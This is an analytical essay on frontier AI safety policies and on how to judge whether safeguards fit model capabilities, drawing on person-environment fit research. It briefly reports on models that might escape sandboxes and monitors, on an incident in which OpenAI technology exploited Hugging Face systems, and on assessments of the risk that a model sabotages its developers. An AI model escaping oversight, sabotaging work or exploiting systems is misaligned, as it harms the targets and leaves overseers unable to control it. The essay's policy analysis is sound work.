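# Measuring Whether AI Safeguards Are Adequate to Capabilities

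## Safety frameworks that match safeguards to capabilities

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most advanced AI models explains how it will look for dangerous abilities in them and what protections it will put in place if it finds any. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents by law. The frameworks deal with rare and very large harms, such as a biological attack that kills thousands of people. Developers cannot study these harms by waiting for them to happen.

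Each framework relies on comparing what a model can do with how strong the protections around it are. Organisational psychologists spent decades on a similar comparison, studying how well a person fits a job. Many of them measured fit by subtracting one score from another, which often led them to wrong conclusions. AI developers may face the same problem, depending on what they compare and how.

### Capability, safeguards and risk

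A capability is what an AI system can do in a stated domain when someone has fully drawn out its abilities. For a car, this would be its top speed on an empty test track rather than the speed at which its owner drives to work. The distinction matters because a model may fail a task when it is poorly prompted or has been trained to refuse, and a determined user may get around either obstacle. A capability evaluation tests how much of a capability a system has, as a track run would for the car with a professional driver and the speed limiter disconnected. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the research nonprofit METR lists full elicitation, meaning tests that do not underestimate the model, among the elements that developers' policies share.

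A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a capability less likely or less severe. AI safeguards include refusal training, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring, and security for the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Oversight refers to the safeguards that let people or other systems check an AI system's work and correct or stop it.

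A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Motorcycle licences in the European Union work similarly. An intermediate licence covers motorcycles of up to 35 kilowatts, and riding a more powerful one requires a full licence. Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains even with safeguards in place.

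Most of what safety frameworks refer to is hard to measure directly, so terms from psychological testing are useful here. A construct is an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from its signs. A measure is a procedure that turns those signs into a score, and measurement error is the part of the score that comes from something other than the construct. For example, a pupil's mathematical ability is a construct, and an exam mark is a measure of it. A headache or lucky guesses would add error to the mark. The ability to help a novice build a biological weapon is also a construct. Since no laboratory will let novices try to build one, evaluators score models on substitutes, such as questions about how to fix a failed laboratory procedure.

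Such scores can systematically underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's automated evaluations as proxies and treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users will later find better tools and techniques. Anthropic's running record of policy versions (2026) includes an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, in which the company admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought a large underestimate unlikely. Safeguards are no easier to measure, because a team's failure to break a filter may reflect the team's limitations as well as the filter's strength.

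### Two ways to decide

A developer can turn these quantities into a decision by means of a step function, a rule whose output stays level and then jumps. The developer sets capability thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … in advance and attaches a set of required safeguards, s₁, s₂, …, to each. Let C be the model's capability, S its safeguards, and tₖ the highest threshold that C has reached. The safeguards are adequate if they meet or exceed the required set:

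S ≥ sₖ

Alternatively, the developer can judge the residual risk R and compare it with the largest risk r that it is willing to accept:

R(C, S, X) ≤ r

X stands for everything else that affects harm, such as who can use the model, how many people want to misuse it and what rival models can already do.

A step function doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and an outsider with the list can check whether the developer met its commitments. But the required safeguards depend only on the last threshold passed, so a model barely over t₁ and one just short of t₂ need the same protection, while a small error in measuring C near a threshold changes the whole requirement. A judgement of residual risk can use far more evidence, but R has no agreed unit, and none of the three frameworks below gives a number for r.

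### Anthropic: from safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally close to a pure step function. When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version, it described the original principle as a set of if-then commitments: if a model exceeded certain capability levels, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Each set of safeguards corresponded to an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the company's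 ability to follow its safety procedures.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version redefined an ASL as a group of safeguards, where the term had previously covered models too. It also dropped prespecified evaluations, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning too early. Staff instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic also downgraded the threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own to a checkpoint, because it had decided that the capability, at the level first chosen, did not require ASL-3.

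In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for its relevant models the same month. The amendment may have been sensible, but under a step function a developer can close a shortfall either by strengthening its safeguards, S, or by rewriting the requirement, sₖ. A reader who sees only the verdict "compliant" cannot tell which has happened.

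Anthropic says the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers, the filters that block dangerous biological and chemical content, and that the standard as a whole was feasible. But it found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Models had clearly come near the thresholds, but staff could not tell whether they had definitely passed them.

Anthropic gives the example of biology, where its models now pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly and easily. The company can therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model is low, but the test results aren't strong evidence that the risk is high either. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which tests what happens in hands-on laboratory work that the quick tests do not cover. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such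 studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The quick tests could distinguish weak models from strong ones, but strong models scored too near the maximum for the tests to show whether they had crossed the danger threshold. The laboratory trial came closer to measuring dangerous capability, but it took too long for its results to cover the newest model.

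Thresholds for AI research were similarly hard to assess. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns the automation of entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its developers' work, so that it would not rely on those assessments alone. Its policy required this kind of analysis only above the threshold.

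Where the evidence was unclear, Anthropic took the precautionary course and applied the stricter safeguards. This is defensible, but it changes the rule so that safeguards apply when nobody can show that C is below tₖ, rather than once C has reached tₖ. The poorer the tests, the earlier the safeguards apply. A company can accept this while the safeguards are practical, as they were for ASL-3, but those for higher levels may not be achievable. Anthropic cites a report on weight security by the research organisation RAND, which describes protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but persuading them is harder when it is unsure itself whether the threshold has been crossed. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to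 make compliance easy, but thought this would betray the intention of the policy.

Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, keeps thresholds and changes what follows from them. Anthropic sets out a table, which it calls a capabilities-to-mitigations map, with four rows:

- help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- help for better-resourced teams in making novel ones, with the potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19;
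- opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets;
- automation of research in key fields, which Anthropic takes a model to have reached if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

Each row of the table has one column for the company's own plan and another for industry-wide recommendations. The recommendations now call for an argument instead of a list of required controls, because Anthropic had come to see a specific list as "overly rigid". In the first row, a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing the model weights. Specific measures appear only as what the argument will "likely require". The recommendations still depend on capability level, but what each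 level requires is now a claim about residual risk.

Anthropic does not bind itself to that column. It cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those others would set the pace and the world might be less safe. In its own column, Anthropic promises for the first row to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it lists projects such as comprehensive logging of its internal AI development, but does not guarantee the resulting level of safety. This change, which PC Gamer reported as the end of the company's promise to pause, removed the unconditional promise but left conditional ones. Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises the same if all its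 competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own risk reduction falls short of theirs. Whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough to proceed therefore now depends partly on other companies' safeguards.

The second half of version 3 is the Risk Report, which Anthropic commits to publishing every three to six months. For each threat, the company must describe the capabilities, the mitigations and their effectiveness, and then assess the remaining risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to dangers that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in the company's governance, must also approve it.

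No finding in a Risk Report automatically stops a release. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, relays the defence that staff are more likely to write honestly and completely if their report cannot block anything. This is plausible, but the policy then has a detailed procedure for estimating R and no rule about what must happen when R is too high. The people in charge decide that using their own judgement.

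Three revisions followed in April and May 2026. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified that the research threshold means a doubling in the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Readers had interpreted the earlier text both ways, which is a problem for anyone designing a test, because either could easily double without the other. Anthropic also stated that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Trust power to request external review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to match the threat more closely.

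### Google DeepMind: from inherent to residual risk

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) follows the risk manager's sequence more explicitly than Anthropic's policy does. Staff first identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the combination of automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for such harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in two of the areas, for harms that are significant but not severe.

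Evaluators next assess inherent risk. Before a new frontier model's first external release, they test how near it is to each critical level, using extra computing power and supporting software to approximate the systems that people will build with it. They set an alert threshold below each critical level because a model might improve past that level between assessments. This gap is a margin for error in C, and Google's staff may move the threshold if progress speeds up. If a model reaches none of the critical levels, Google deems its risk acceptable and can stop the process without making any finding about safeguards.

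If the model reaches a level, Google applies security measures, which protect the weights, and deployment measures, such as safety training, monitoring and account checks, which counter misuse or misaligned behaviour. Staff then assess the remaining risk by attacking the safeguards and modelling the threats. At a critical level, they must also make a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. A governance body reviews the result before external release. This requirement also covers high-risk internal uses in the areas of AI research and misalignment, but it does not cover internal use or further development in the misuse areas.

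Whether safeguards count as adequate depends on more than the model's capability, C, and the safeguards, S. Reviewers may also consider the scale of the release, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what is already on the market. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if another company's model is equally capable and has weaker protections. The same model with the same safeguards could therefore fail the review one month and pass it the next, only because a competitor had released an equally capable model with weaker protections.

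Under Google's principle of proportionality, a mitigation should be proportionate to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". This balancing is clearest in Google's security recommendations, which use RAND's scale of protection against progressively stronger attackers. For a model that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, Google recommends a level just above the second, although it grants that well-resourced states might want to steal the model. It argues that defenders could adapt after a theft, so the benefit of stronger security probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation. For a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level four despite that harm. The two requirements therefore differ partly because Google considers security's effect on innovation, which a comparison of capability with safeguards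 leaves out.

For security, Google's framework still resembles a step function, with a recommended level for each critical capability. Staff may depart from these levels if they "otherwise assess" that security is adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. For deployment, the decision rests entirely on a judgement of residual risk, which Google acknowledges will often involve some subjective analysis.

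### OpenAI: "sufficiently" minimised risk

OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a stated goal.

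The two levels also differ in when safeguards are required. At High, OpenAI must have them in place before deployment, along with suitable security during development. At Critical, it must also have them in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In 2025 the company had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so its framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified them, which is the clearest example of a step function in the three current frameworks.

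Once a model reaches a capability threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no probability to the phrase. Instead, it sets out a review procedure based on two reports. One covers the model's capabilities. The other lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. For every safeguard, staff are to choose a measure of efficacy and a threshold that it must reach, which gives safeguards something like the explicit scoring that capability evaluations have. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads both reports, along with the threat model and the baseline risk from other developers' models. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient. The company's leadership then makes the final decision, which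 rests on a judgement of the remaining risk.

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than Google's general allowance for what is already on the market.

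OpenAI notes that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitors that constrain it, and so compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A rise in C can therefore lower S even when the developer's safeguards stay the same. This possibility became a practical concern in the summer of 2026.

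### OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet new, stricter controls, and monitored every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

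OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave a fuller account. The company said it was slowing down because of the preliminary evidence about Astra and an incident in which OpenAI's technology had exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its performance, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. A significant number of Astra workloads had yet to be moved into more secure environments, with safety and alignment work given priority.

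Before the summer, OpenAI monitored the uses it considered most dangerous, but not every training run in which a model could use tools. It then began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools in models at least as capable as Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. If a likely breach of a critical boundary sets off an alarm and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

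OpenAI's response is hard to classify under its 2025 framework, which calls for a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out Critical, and it let some training and evaluation of Astra continue under the stricter controls. It did not state in either announcement whether those controls were the safeguards it still had to specify for Critical. Much as Anthropic had done in biology, it added protection because it could not tell whether the threshold had been crossed. It then decided for each workload whether it was safe enough to resume. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, and it promised to revise the framework.

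### Anthropic delays training and release, November 2026

Anthropic's slowdown became public on 30 November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on regulating and slowing AI development. Amodei presented the company's measures as first steps towards a framework that he wants legislators to adopt. The essay describes three separate restraints, which some coverage conflated.

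Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next generation by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). The company wanted to improve the protection of the weights and the model's alignment. Neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

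Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it found that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard more capable models need. It also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Johnson, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), quotes both statements but mistakenly applies the six-week delay to the model's release rather than to pretraining. The release pause has no set end date and lasts until the classifiers are good enough. Rojas, in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), distinguishes the measures and notes that models already on sale were unaffected.

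Each restraint pairs a stage of a model's life with the safeguards that matter most at that stage: weight security and alignment before training, monitoring before wide internal use, and misuse filters before release. A single overall safeguard score would have hidden these differences. A company could have excellent misuse filters but poorly guarded weights, and whether that was adequate would depend on which stage came next.

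It is harder to establish how much Anthropic lost by the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time, "but far from all". A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out, since they do not know the original schedule. The staff transfers are somewhat better evidence that the company gave something up. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that it had already shifted dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

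OpenAI had acted on a threshold published in advance, even if it could not tell whether Astra had crossed it. The quoted explanations for Anthropic's delay include no threshold. The company judged that its protections were not good enough for what it was about to build. Its policy leaves it free to make that judgement, but outsiders have no list they can use to check it or to predict the next one.

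ABC News reports that Amodei nonetheless proposes, among other measures, a legal bar on training or deploying any model that passes a set level of capability if its safety and security have not improved to match. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies voluntarily adopt common limits on capability and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. He proposed measuring capability partly by pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before any later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning,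 the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss alone would miss any dangerous skill a model picked up there.

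## What it means for safeguards to fit capabilities

The frameworks and the proposals to tie capability limits to safety progress all assume that safeguards can match what a model can do. But "match" has several meanings, and a model that passes under one can fail under another. Organisational psychologists found the same ambiguity when they asked whether a person fits a job.

### Fit between a person and a job

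Research on how well people fit their jobs is often traced to Frank Parsons, who in 1909 wrote what was essentially a manual for careers counsellors. Parsons thought that people whose work didn't suit their aptitudes would be inefficient, unenthusiastic and badly paid (Edwards, 2008, *Person-Environment Fit in Organizations*). Later psychologists turned the idea into person-environment fit theory. Its core claim is that stress comes from how the person and the job compare, rather than from either separately (Edwards, Caplan and Harrison, 1998, *Person-Environment Fit Theory*). For example, a heavy workload need not strain someone who has the time and skill to do it.

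The theory distinguishes two comparisons. Needs-supplies fit compares what a person wants with what the job provides, such as desired and actual pay. Demands-abilities fit compares what the job requires with what the worker can do, and is the closer analogy for AI. A model's capability creates a demand for protection, and safeguards are the developer's means of meeting it. These terms can be confusing because the worker's abilities correspond to the safeguards, not the AI's capabilities.

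Edwards reviewed nearly a century of theories of fit and found most of them too vague. A weak theory predicts only that better fit goes with better results. A stronger one specifies whether exceeding a requirement has the same effect as falling short of it, and whether a match at a low level has the same effect as a match at a high level.

Researchers in business strategy had a similar problem when they studied whether a firm's strategy suited its market. Venkatraman (1986), in *The Concept of Fit in Strategy Research*, distinguished six meanings of fit and argued that each needs its own formula and statistical test. Researchers often argued for one meaning and then tested another, which could change their conclusions. Jauch, Osborn and Glueck, for example, multiplied measures of strategy by measures of the environment to make 72 products, and none had a statistically significant effect on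 financial performance. Venkatraman and Prescott instead measured how far each business departed from the way the most successful businesses in its environment used their resources. Businesses that departed further tended to perform worse. The two results are compatible because the studies tested different claims about fit.

### Four notions of fit

People who call safeguards adequate usually mean one of four things. As before, C is a model's capability and S its safeguards. Some of the formulas work only if C and S are measured on the same scale. Finding such a scale is a separate problem, and the numbers below are given as if one existed.

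Equality means that safeguards match capability, as a shoe matches a foot:

S = C

Misfit is |C − S|, the absolute difference between capabilities (C) and safeguards (S), so a mismatch in either direction is equally bad. Venkatraman calls this matching. A looser version accepts any difference up to some tolerance d (|C − S| ≤ d). In 1979, the psychologist Kulka proposed something similar for jobs, in which strain changes only once misfit passes a certain range.

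Sufficiency means that safeguards reach at least what the capability demands, as a ladder has to reach the roof but may be longer:

S ≥ q(C)

Here q(C) is the amount of safeguards that capability C requires. For a model with safeguards S, the misfit is the shortfall, max(0, q(C) − S), which is zero if the model meets or exceeds the requirement. The frameworks' step functions are sufficiency rules in which q is constant between thresholds.

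Proportionality means that safeguards rise with capability at some rate k, as a doctor increases the dose of some drugs with a patient's weight:

S = a + kC, with k > 0

Strict proportionality sets the starting level a to zero. The notion describes a pattern across models, so a developer's record can fit it even if every model on the record is underprotected. Suppose that a model needs safeguards equal to its capability, and that a developer always stays three points behind. Its safeguards rise by one point for every point of capability, exactly as they should, and are never adequate. (Google uses "proportionality" differently, for weighing a safeguard against the impact of the risk.)

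Moderation means that safeguards change how strongly capability leads to harm, as a seat belt changes how strongly the speed of a crash leads to injury. With H for expected harm, Venkatraman's equation for moderation becomes:

H = b₀ + b₁C + b₂S + b₃CS

One more unit of capability then changes expected harm by b₁ + b₃S. If b₁ is positive and b₃ is negative, extra capability adds less harm when safeguards are stronger. The equation does not specify the right level of safeguards. To judge a particular model, an evaluator has to add a limit on expected harm, H ≤ r, and so assesses residual risk as well as how safeguards moderate the effect of capability.

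The product CS does not measure how well C and S match. A model with C = 9 and S = 1 has the same product as a model with C = 3 and S = 3, although the first is badly mismatched and the second is perfectly matched. Edwards and colleagues excluded studies that relied on such products from their review for this reason.

The moderation equation also does not cover the case OpenAI raised, in which a model's hacking skills weaken its own safeguards. Venkatraman would call this mediation, another of the six meanings of fit, and modeling it requires a second equation in which S depends on C.

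### Two matched models

Suppose a weak model has C = 2 and S = 2, while a strong one has C = 9 and S = 9. Both score perfectly under equality, satisfy proportionality with k = 1, and satisfy sufficiency if the requirement is q(C) = C.

Suppose that without safeguards the weak model would cause 10 units of expected harm and the strong one 10,000. The weak model's safeguards prevent half of that harm and the strong model's prevent 99%, which leaves 5 units from the weak model and 100 from the strong one. The strong model's safeguards are far better and match its capabilities just as well, but it still causes twenty times as much expected harm, and only moderation measures that difference.

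Equality between the two scores would give the right answer on a better scale, one where safeguards earn a 9 only if they bring the strong model's expected harm down to 5 as well. But building that scale requires knowing how capability and safeguards combine to produce harm, so someone must first do the work of a risk model.

Treating all matches alike has caused problems in job research. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had found little relationship between job satisfaction and how well people's interests suited their work. According to *Misfit matters*, a re-examination of that research, the underlying studies rarely distinguished matches at low levels from matches at high levels, or jobs that offer too much of something from jobs that offer too little.

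### Whether safeguards can be excessive

A weak model with heavy safeguards might have C = 2 and S = 8, while a strong model with hardly any protection might have C = 8 and S = 2. Under equality, each has a misfit of 6, so a developer that ranked its problems by |C − S| would give an overprotected chatbot the same priority as a barely protected model with weapons expertise. Under sufficiency with q(C) = C, the weak model has no shortfall and the strong one has a shortfall of 6. Both models depart from a proportional rule, in opposite directions. Under moderation, the weak model's expected harm is low even without safeguards, so its heavy safeguards barely reduce it.

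If safety is the only outcome that counts, it makes sense to judge safeguards by whether they are sufficient. A model cannot have too many safeguards as long as extra ones never increase harm. Schönbrodt's *Testing fit patterns with polynomial regression models* distinguishes numerical congruence, where two scores are equal, from a fit pattern, where the best outcome comes from pairing particular levels of two variables. In the strong version of a fit pattern, if a certain level of safeguards is best for a certain level of capability, that capability must also be best for those safeguards. Harm alone produces no such pairing, because a strong model is safest with maximum safeguards, but the safest model to use with those safeguards is the weakest one available.

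In person-environment fit theory, having more than enough of something can have three effects. It may make no difference, as when health insurance covers more than a person's care costs. It may help, because people can save spare money for later or use spare control over their work to meet other needs. It may also do harm, as when a person has more company at work than they need and loses privacy.

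Safeguards beyond what a model's capabilities require can be useless, helpful or harmful. A filter for virology questions does nothing on a model that knows no virology. Strong security around today's model may be ready in time for the next one, which is valuable when capability can pass a threshold between two assessments. But a filter that blocks a vaccine researcher makes the model less useful, and the engineers who maintain it aren't available for other work. If that other work was protecting the model's weights, the unneeded filter has made the world less safe. Even then, the danger comes from the weak security, which an evaluator would find by looking for shortfalls.

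Workplace studies suggest that the effect of a surplus has to be measured case by case. Edwards and colleagues describe a 1969 study in which Locke plotted satisfaction against the difference between what workers had and what they wanted. Satisfaction kept rising for pay, but for the length of the working week it rose and then fell. In a study of 318 workers in 23 occupations, French, Caplan, Harrison and others found that depression was higher among people whose jobs were either more or less complex than they wanted, and that it increased more steeply when the job was too complex.

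The evidence on demands and abilities, which are closer to the AI case, is weaker than it looks. Most of the few studies reported that dissatisfaction rose both when demands exceeded abilities and when abilities exceeded demands. But their methods assumed this pattern, so they could not have found that surplus ability was harmless. An evaluator who scores models by |C − S| and concludes that heavy safeguards are a problem would make the same mistake.

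The shape of the relationship between fit and outcomes can also depend on the outcome studied. In *Curvilinear relationships in person‐environment fit research*, Vleugels and Flatau‐Harrison (2023) proposed that better fit has a straight-line relationship with attitudes, such as job satisfaction, but a curved one with behaviour, such as helping colleagues. Their surveys of 212 employees, taken four weeks apart, supported the idea.

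The choice of outcome determines whether safeguards are excessive. Suppose a model would cause 96 units of expected harm without safeguards. Each unit of safeguards halves the remaining harm but adds 4 units of expense and lost usefulness.

| Units of safeguards | Remaining harm | Cost of safeguards | Harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
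| 6 | 1.5 | 24 | 25.5 |

Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the model is overprotected. Someone who counts only harm will prefer six units to four, and would prefer seven to six, while someone who counts both harm and cost will choose four and consider the fifth excessive.

Even when the burden of safeguards is counted, having too few is worse than having too many. Two units too few add 10 to the total of harm and burden, while two units too many add 3.5. This is because the first units prevent much more harm than later ones, but every unit adds the same burden. The difference would be smaller if each extra unit added more burden than the last, as it might if stricter filters blocked more and more legitimate work.

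In the same example, if the model were twice as dangerous, with 192 units of harm to prevent, the best amount of safeguards would rise from four units to five. Each further doubling would add one more unit. Safeguards should therefore increase with capability, but at a rate that depends on how capability turns into harm, so the proportional rule S = kC may be wrong.

Many people would object to adding catastrophic harm and lost convenience into a single total. They could instead set a limit on harm and use the fewest safeguards that meet it. If the limit is 3 units of harm, they need five units of safeguards. A sixth would be excessive only in that it reduces convenience and the limit doesn't require it. This is a sufficiency rule whose requirement comes from an estimate of harm.

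### One unprotected route

A model can have strong safeguards on average and still leave one route to harm almost unprotected. Suppose that people could misuse a model through its public chat page, through the interface that programmers use, through versions that customers train, or by stealing its weights. Each route needs a safeguard score of at least 6, and the scores are 9, 9, 9 and 1, in that order. The average is 7, so the model passes a test based on averages, although almost nothing protects the weights.

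If a model's capability and its average safeguard score are both 7, a test of equality gives a misfit of zero even when one route is open. A test of proportionality has the same flaw, because a developer can raise its average from one model to the next without protecting that route. A study of moderation could also find that safeguards greatly reduce harm overall, only because most of the incidents it covered came through protected routes.

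The average hides the failure because surpluses cancel shortfalls. Three routes each have 3 points more than they need, which together outweigh the 5 points missing from the fourth. But a surplus on one route makes up for a shortage on another only if the same protection works on both. Checking who holds an account may help protect both the chat page and the programmers' interface, but it does nothing about a thief who runs a stolen copy. Raising the first three scores from 9 to 10 would improve the average without making the thief's task any harder.

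A sufficiency rule avoids this if the developer applies it to every route j separately:

Sⱼ ≥ qⱼ(Cⱼ) for every j

This means judging the model by its worst margin, the smallest value of Sⱼ − qⱼ(Cⱼ), which is −5 in the example. Capability also has a subscript because a model may be more dangerous by one route than by another. For example, a thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its refusals, which a user of the chat page cannot do.

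Layers of protection on the same route can make up for one another. If a filter and a monitor each miss one dangerous request in ten, and they fail independently, only one in a hundred gets through. But a disguise that gets past the filter may also get past the monitor, and then the true figure could be close to one in ten. An evaluator can reasonably combine the layers on each route into one score, but should then check each route separately.

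Judging a model by its worst route may be too strict for casual misuse. Few people can steal a model's weights, whereas millions can open a chat page, so it is reasonable to weight each route by how many attempts at misuse it attracts. This works less well for a small number of determined attackers, who will look for another way in when they find the first one closed. Because they switch routes, a weighting based on past attempts will be wrong once the developer has closed the popular ones.

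Some overall scores are better than an average. In the measure that Venkatraman and Prescott used for businesses, the researcher specifies an ideal profile with a target sⱼ for each dimension and calculates the distance from it:

D = √Σ wⱼ(Sⱼ − sⱼ)²

The weights wⱼ reflect how much each dimension matters. Because the differences are squared, surpluses can't cancel shortfalls. But D penalizes surpluses as well as shortfalls, and with equal weights it gives the same score whether one route is 2 points short or four routes are each 1 point short. Leaving surpluses out of the sum would solve the first problem, and a score of zero would then mean that no route falls short. Acting on any other score would still require a breakdown by route.

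The targets are also harder to find for AI than for businesses. Venkatraman and Prescott took their targets from the top 10% of performers in each environment. AI developers have no comparable record of which safeguards prevented catastrophes.

The same reasoning applies to different threats. An overall score could rise because protection against biological misuse improved, even while protection against sabotage got worse.

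### A requirement set too low

Safeguards can also meet a requirement that is too low. Suppose a model needs a safeguard score of 8 to keep its risk acceptable, but the developer requires only 5 and the model scores 6. The model passes under the developer's sufficiency rule. Let q(C) be the stated requirement and q*(C) the one that would be enough. The developer has shown that S ≥ q(C), which establishes compliance, but adequacy requires S ≥ q*(C).

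The other notions have the same problem in different forms. A proportional rule can have too low a rate k or too low a starting level a. Under equality, the scale itself can be wrong, because someone had to decide which safeguards get the same number as a given capability. Moderation doesn't use a stated requirement, so a good estimate of H would show that too much risk remained. But the developer still has to choose the limit r, and could set it too high. Outsiders can at least debate a limit on harm more easily than a list of technical controls, since they can ask directly whether the public should accept that much risk.

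In person-environment fit theory, Edwards and colleagues distinguish objective fit, between the person and the job as they really are, from subjective fit, between the two as the person sees them. They call the match between the real job and the perceived one "contact with reality." By analogy, a developer that sets its safeguard requirement too low has good subjective fit but poor contact with reality.

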